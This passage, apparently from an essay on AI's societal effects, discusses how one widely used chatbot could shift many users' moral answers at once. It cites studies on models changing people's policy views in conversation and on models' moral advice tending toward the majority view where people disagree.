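Finally, Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If its developer changes how it handles a moral question, all those users may get a different kind of answer at about the same time, whereas newspapers with different policies can partly offset one another.

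Competition between AI companies may not provide the same variety. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, and most discussed policy proposals with it. About 44% of those who did said the conversation had changed their views, and the models' effects on opinion didn't differ significantly overall. The models had no instructions to persuade or to present two sides, so the study tested ordinary conversation about policy. People's opinions didn't become more alike and, if anything, spread out slightly.

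A widely used system could also make moral questions look more settled than they are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' advice on real moral dilemmas with people's judgments. The models' advice matched those judgments well where most people agreed, but where people were divided, it tended toward the majority view and left out much of the disagreement.
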